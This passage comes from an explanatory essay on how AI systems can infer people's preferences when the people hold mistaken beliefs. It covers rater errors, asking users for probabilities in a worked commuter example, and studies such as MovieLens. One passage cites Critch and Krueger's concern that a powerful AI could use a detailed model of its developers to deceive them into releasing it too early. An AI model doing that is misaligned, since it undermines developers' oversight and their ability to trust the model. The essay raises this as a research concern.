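For this to work, the model has to misjudge what the rater misjudged. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. If the rater only lacks information, hiding the same information from the model may be enough. If the rater also overlooks things they can see, developers could ask the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model that imitates a person's mistakes in what it writes may still represent the truth internally. Lang and Forré did no experiments. One way to check whether such a model shares the raters' mistakes would be to ask raters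 what they thought had happened in some of the clips.

### Training and informing raters

Developers can also try to make raters' choices match the formula more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this in their delivery game. Players lost one point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They all learned these rewards beforehand, so the researchers knew which clip each formula favoured.

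| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Developers can't display the numbers in real training, because they would need to know the rewards they are trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate regret worked within one game but didn't carry over to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and trained people did report more trouble concentrating. But untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

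In the wording experiments, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the rewards in the clip and where it ended. This wording significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so the results may depend on a few people's habits.

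The system did worse when it learned from people trained to use summed reward than when it learned from untrained people, even though the trained people's answers fitted the summed-reward formula better.

Asking raters about immediate outcomes, or showing them clips that end in the same state, could help keep their beliefs about the future out of the ratings. But a system that used only such answers would lose whatever raters know about what comes next. Asking about good decisions invites raters to use their beliefs about the future, so the accuracy of those beliefs matters more. Participants in the delivery game knew the rules and rewards, and the researchers neither measured nor tried to change what participants thought would happen next.

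Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest showing raters new examples of the agent's behaviour as training goes on. The examples should be a fair sample, because a developer who hid the crashes could steer raters towards the answers they wanted. Even a fair sample doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since two people can watch the same ten drives and form different beliefs about how often the car will crash. Unusually, Gong and Zhang asked people in their study of coffee-carrying robots how likely they thought a mishap was.

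## Whether an AI should ask people what they believe

An AI system could ask users and raters what they expect, much as economists ask survey respondents, and use the answers to interpret their choices. For the commuter's assistant, this would take five steps.

1. The assistant finds the belief on which the inferred preference turns. For a commuter who takes the road on 73% of mornings, the dislike of the bridge is 30 − 60q minutes, where q is the chance they give to a jam.
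2. It asks for that belief as a probability: "On a typical morning last month, what did you think was the percent chance that the bridge would jam?" It asks about last month because it wants the belief behind choices it has already seen.
3. It allows for error in the answer, using evidence on how people with a given belief tend to reply.
4. It updates its estimates of the belief and the preference together.
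5. It acts on the preference, using the best available probabilities instead of the commuter's. If live data put the chance of a jam at 5%, the bridge will take 23 minutes on average, so the assistant compares 23 minutes plus the dislike with 40 minutes by road.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, with an extra term for the answer:

P(preference, belief | choices, answer) is proportional to P(preference, belief) × P(choices | preference, belief) × P(answer | belief)

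The last term assumes that errors in the answer have nothing to do with what the person wants.

Economists already do versions of the first four steps. The fifth is different because an economist predicting the commuter's route keeps the commuter's own belief in the model, but an assistant trying to help the commuter replaces it.

The answer doesn't always have to be precise. This morning the bridge is better if the commuter's dislike of it is under 17 minutes, which is true if q is above about 22%. If the commuter only answers 0, 50 or 100, an answer of 50 means the dislike could be anywhere from −15 to 15 minutes. That whole range is under 17, so the bridge is still the right advice.

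### What one question is worth

Asking is worthwhile if the answer might change what the assistant does and the expected improvement is worth the trouble. Suppose the assistant thinks the commuter is equally likely to dislike the bridge as much as 24 extra minutes of travel or not to dislike it at all. With a 5% chance of a jam, the bridge counts as 47 minutes in the first case and 23 in the second. The average is 35 minutes, less than the road's 40, so the assistant should recommend the bridge if it doesn't ask.

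If the commuter's answer showed for certain whether they had the 24-minute dislike, the assistant would send someone with it by road, which takes 40 minutes, and someone without it over the bridge, which takes 23. The average would be 31.5 minutes, so the question is worth 3.5 minutes that morning, though its value depends on the traffic.

| Chance of a jam in the live data | Average cost without asking | Average cost after a perfect answer | Value of the question |
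|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 minutes (bridge) | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 35 minutes (bridge) | 31.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 10% | 38 minutes (bridge) | 33 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30% | 40 minutes (road) | 39 minutes | 1 minute |
| 50% | 40 minutes (road) | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |

In the last row the road is better for everyone, so the answer couldn't change the advice.

Errors in people's answers make the question less valuable. Suppose people report the belief they acted on with probability a, and the other belief otherwise. With a 5% chance of a jam, the question is then worth 12a − 8.5 minutes, or nothing if that is negative. At 80% accuracy it is worth 1.1 minutes. Below about 71% it is worth nothing, because the assistant should recommend the bridge whatever the commuter says.

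An assistant that assumed every answer was true could do worse than one that never asked. At 60% accuracy, following its advice would take the commuter 36.3 minutes on average, compared with 35 minutes if it never asked. The third step of the procedure prevents this.

A single answer can also help with many decisions. If it saved 3.5 minutes on each of 200 mornings, the total would be almost 12 hours. The estimated dislike remains useful even if the commuter's opinion of the traffic later changes.

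### Choices, instructions and questions

An assistant could instead ask people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared what an AI model learns from people's instructions with what it learns from their choices. In the study, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for a model that would choose on their behalf. They later made 13 similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the model's predictions.

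| What the AI model received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Just two choices were as informative as the written instructions, unless the choices were easy ones that most people would make the same way. The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that the difficulty for people was putting their preferences into words.

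People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%. Among those for whom the method made a difference, only 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Letting users decide how an assistant learns about them may therefore not produce the best results.

But Ellis and Huang told participants the odds of every lottery, so participants didn't have to form beliefs about the chance of winning. The advantage of choices over instructions could shrink or disappear when people have to judge the odds themselves, and the experiment doesn't test this.

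An AI system can also help people express their preferences by interviewing them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgments. The 388 participants each did one of three tasks: choosing news articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or judging whether an email address is valid. For the article and email tasks, GPT-4 predicted judgments better after asking open-ended questions than after reading people's own written descriptions. For the bread task, it did about as well either way. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and the interviews didn't visibly change their preferences.

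The email task measured people's beliefs about the rules for email addresses. Only one kind of interview, in which the model made up addresses and had people judge them, was significantly better than asking nothing. For some beliefs, concrete examples may work better than direct questions.

General questions about preferences can miss what affects people's ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, then rated responses from 21 language models. Features not included in the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

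Asking badly chosen questions can be worse than asking none. *PrefDisco* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find out what a user wants from an answer, which can vary by task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of models' attempts to ask made their answers fit the user worse than a generic answer would.

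Bose and colleagues built a system that learns which preferences tend to go together, then asks whichever question should reveal most about the rest. They scored its answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions it averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking anything, scored about 75.5. The users were simulated, so the five-point gain over not asking may not hold for real people.

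*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to choose questions for investors, and it too has been tested only in simulation. The system can compare different types of question because each type has a formula for how likely each answer is, given what the investor wants. A percent-chance question could be another type, though the system would also have to track what the investor believes. It favours questions that reduce its uncertainty about how the investor would rank the options. In the commuter example, learning whether q is 40% or 60% would reduce uncertainty about the dislike but wouldn't change this morning's advice, so an assistant should also consider whether the answer would affect what it recommends.

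Bose and colleagues give an example in which asking only about preferences could be dangerous. A pregnant woman with a headache asks an AI for help. She doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm her baby, so if the AI asked whether she minded taking it, she might truthfully say no.

### Asking people what they expect

The closest thing to a field test comes from MovieLens, a film-recommendation website. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes how, between March 2023 and May 2024, the site's homepage showed members sets of eight films they hadn't seen and asked what rating they expected to give each one and how sure they were. The researchers wanted to distinguish people who skip a film because they know they dislike that kind from people who skip it because they aren't sure it is any good, since viewing records look the same for both.

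In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked 551 of these expectations against ratings that members entered at least a day later. Members' expectations correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54–0.59 for better recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the expectations to all the machine predictions reduced the average squared error by 26%. For old films with many ratings, though, the machine predictions were at least as accurate as the members' expectations.

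These results show that people know things about their own tastes that a recommender doesn't, but an expected rating still mixes belief with preference. Someone who expects to give a horror film two stars may hate horror, or may have heard that this film is bad. Inaccurate expectations can also help us infer preferences. If someone expects to give a musical two stars and then gives it four and a half, the mistake suggests they may have avoided musicals because of a false belief.

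Other researchers have asked people who work with AI for probabilities, but for different purposes. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimated the chance that a blood cell was of a particular type. The aim was to make their estimates more accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people reported how likely an AI was to have picked the right piece, and whether they would accept its choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or give clearer instructions.

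Answers like these could reveal preferences. Suppose someone checks the AI's work unless they think it is at least 80% likely to be right, and checking always catches a mistake. At 80%, the trouble of checking is as bad to them as a 20% chance of an uncaught mistake, so they consider an uncaught mistake five times as bad as checking. The study used the answers to see how well people could tell the AI's right choices from its wrong ones, not to infer what they cared about.

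In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues apply the economists' method to AI models. They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate how much weight it gives to different kinds of mistake. No published study seems to do this with an AI system's human users and then have the system act on the results.

### Objections to asking

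The most obvious problem with asking is that people may not answer. MovieLens displayed its question 3 million times and got no answer 98.8% of the time. The members who answered and later rated the same film may not be typical. An assistant could ask less often, and only when the answer would affect something the person cares about. People might be more willing to answer one question about a daily commute or a pension than repeated questions about films.

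Some answers will be unreliable, as survey researchers have found with "fifty-fifty". An assistant can allow for that if it knows roughly how common the errors are, and drop questions whose answers are too noisy to change its advice. People who report a belief accurately but didn't act on it are harder to deal with. The formula above treats the reported belief and the belief behind the choices as the same, so it would need another term for the chance that they differ.

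People also have far too many beliefs for an assistant to ask about them all. MovieLens first drew its questions from about 10,000 films, then cut the list to about 1,100 because so few members replied. Aridor and colleagues point out that expectations are correlated across people and films, so a recommender can estimate many of the missing ones, just as it estimates missing ratings.

This doesn't help with a belief that the assistant hasn't thought of. If the commuter wrongly believes that the bridge charges a toll, an assistant that asks only about jams could still conclude that the commuter dislikes the bridge. An open question such as "Why do you usually take the road?" might reveal the belief. Li and colleagues found that interviews raised considerations that people hadn't thought of themselves.

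People may also answer strategically. Suppose a commuter doesn't mind the bridge but thinks it jams half the time. If they honestly say 50%, the assistant will send them over the bridge. If they don't trust its traffic data, they expect that trip to take 50 minutes, and they can get the assistant to keep choosing the road by saying 10%. The more they disagree with the assistant about the facts, the stronger their reason to mislead it. Letting people tell the assistant to use their own estimate would remove that reason. Raters have a different reason to exaggerate. A rater who wants all self-driving cars to be cautious could overstate the chance of a crash.

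A record of someone's mistaken beliefs could also be used against them. A company that knew which customers overestimated the risk of burglary could sell them alarms they don't need. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, recommend research on inferring human beliefs, but warn that a detailed enough model of a person could be used to work out what to show or tell them to make them believe something false. They worry that a powerful AI system could deceive its developers this way into releasing it too early.

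When a system asks people what they believe, they know it is collecting their beliefs and can refuse to answer. They may have less control over inferences made without asking. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people saw what a language model had inferred about them from their earlier conversations. They were mostly curious, but most found at least one inference distressing. One woman was disturbed that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated. She didn't say this was wrong, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to infer it. An assistant could reduce these risks by deleting an answer after using it for the decision at hand, although the preference it inferred would still be sensitive.

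### Telling people the odds

An assistant could tell people the facts, then watch what they choose. Once a commuter believes that the bridge jams one morning in ten, they will take the road 73% of the time if they have the 24-minute dislike and about 20% of the time if they have none. If the assistant initially thought the two cases equally likely, seeing the commuter take the road once would raise the probability of the 24-minute dislike to about 79%. The commuter would also be better informed, whatever the assistant learned.

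This is clearly the better approach for the pregnant woman, since she needs to know about the risk and the AI doesn't need to measure her ignorance. For raters, Dandekar and colleagues suggest developing better ways to make people's beliefs accurate before they rate.

But people may not fully accept what an AI tells them. In an experiment from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated the probability that someone in a photo was over 21 and received an AI's recommendation. Those who were more confident in their own estimates gave the recommendation less weight, and those who thought the AI was accurate gave it more.

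Suppose a commuter with no dislike of the bridge thinks it jams half the time, hears that the figure is 10%, and revises their belief only to 30%. They will now take the road about 45% of the time. An assistant that assumed they believed the 10% figure would wrongly infer a dislike of the bridge equivalent to 12 minutes. Asking again what they believe, as economists do in information experiments, would reveal that their estimate is still 30%.

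An assistant could also give people choices with known odds, as Ellis and Huang did. It could ask, "If the bridge were certain to take 30 minutes, would you take it or the 40-minute road?" The answer gives some information about a person's dislike of the bridge without depending on their beliefs about jams. For a new user, a few questions like this might be better than asking about beliefs, provided people can predict what they would do.

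New choices with stated odds are less useful to a developer who already has millions of ratings or recorded trips, because they don't reveal why people made the old choices. Asking people what they expected at the time could help the developer reinterpret those records, if people can still remember. For ratings, the developer could ask while the rater is looking at the response.

### Using someone's values without their beliefs

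The last step of the procedure replaces a person's beliefs with ones the assistant considers better. In the commuter's case, most people who want to get to work quickly would be glad to avoid a mistake about traffic. But suppose an investor keeps their savings in a bank because they expect stocks to crash, and an AI that manages their money buys stocks because it thinks a crash is unlikely. The AI is pursuing the investor's goal, but it is making a bet they had decided against, and they will bear the loss if it is wrong.

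Whether an assistant should substitute its own probabilities for a person's depends partly on whose are better. For a commuter who doesn't mind the bridge, following the assistant's 5% saves an average of 17 minutes if that figure is right, but adds an average of 10 if the commuter's 50% is right. The assistant should therefore use its own figure if it thinks there is more than a 37% chance that its figure is the correct one. But the commuter may have seen roadworks that the traffic data don't include. Their answer is evidence about the bridge as well as about their preferences, so the best probability may lie between the two. In the MovieLens study, Chen and colleagues got the most accurate predictions by combining members' expectations with the machine predictions.

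Critch and Krueger note that people might want an AI to defer to them even when they are mistaken, as a policy for keeping humans in control. They compare two rules. Under one, the AI defers when the person is more likely to be right. Under the other, it defers when the person will later believe that it should have. The rules conflict when the person is wrong but still wants to decide.

In one example, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it. An intern who knew about the allergy, and assumed the doctor did too, would have to conclude that the doctor wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. The intern would be more sensible to suspect that the doctor doesn't know, and to ask her. The intern then uses a guess about the doctor's beliefs to start a conversation instead of secretly changing the prescription.

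An AI assistant could usually do the same by saying that the bridge is clear and letting the commuter choose. If it has to act without consulting the commuter, as a self-driving car might, it could ask in advance whose estimate to use when the two of them disagree. Someone who says "mine" has expressed a preference about who decides, which the commuter model leaves out.

It can also be hard to tell which beliefs to correct. The commuter's 24-minute dislike of the bridge might come from a false belief that it is unsafe. If the dislike disappears once they learn the true risk, it came from the belief. If they accept the figures and are still frightened, the assistant should treat the fear as something they care about. Asking how likely they think a collapse is would help the assistant distinguish these cases, but it might not think to ask.

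Gabriel adds that correcting people's factual errors and reasoning leaves harmful goals in place. Someone who wants to hurt themselves or another person may be well informed, so an AI that serves informed preferences still needs limits on what it will do.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more broadly that preferences are the wrong target for AI. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and these preferences change with context and over a lifetime. Some of those changes come from better information. But someone may also choose a new way of life, or come to want less because they have so little, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are necessarily better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet agreed standards for its role. It would be unsure about what people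 want, respect their autonomy, help them make informed choices and avoid harming others.

They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. The commuter's problem is one of these tasks. The approach may not work for a career or medical decision, because a person may be unable to weigh one value against another in minutes or dollars. Asking them for a probability could still clear up a factual mistake, but the assistant wouldn't learn from it which option is best for them.

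Beliefs still matter if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right. They say a good assistant needs to learn each user's preferences, even if satisfying them isn't its ultimate aim. They also point out that raters often judge whether a response meets a standard, such as truthfulness, rather than simply saying what they would like for themselves. A rater who thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president can misapply that standard.
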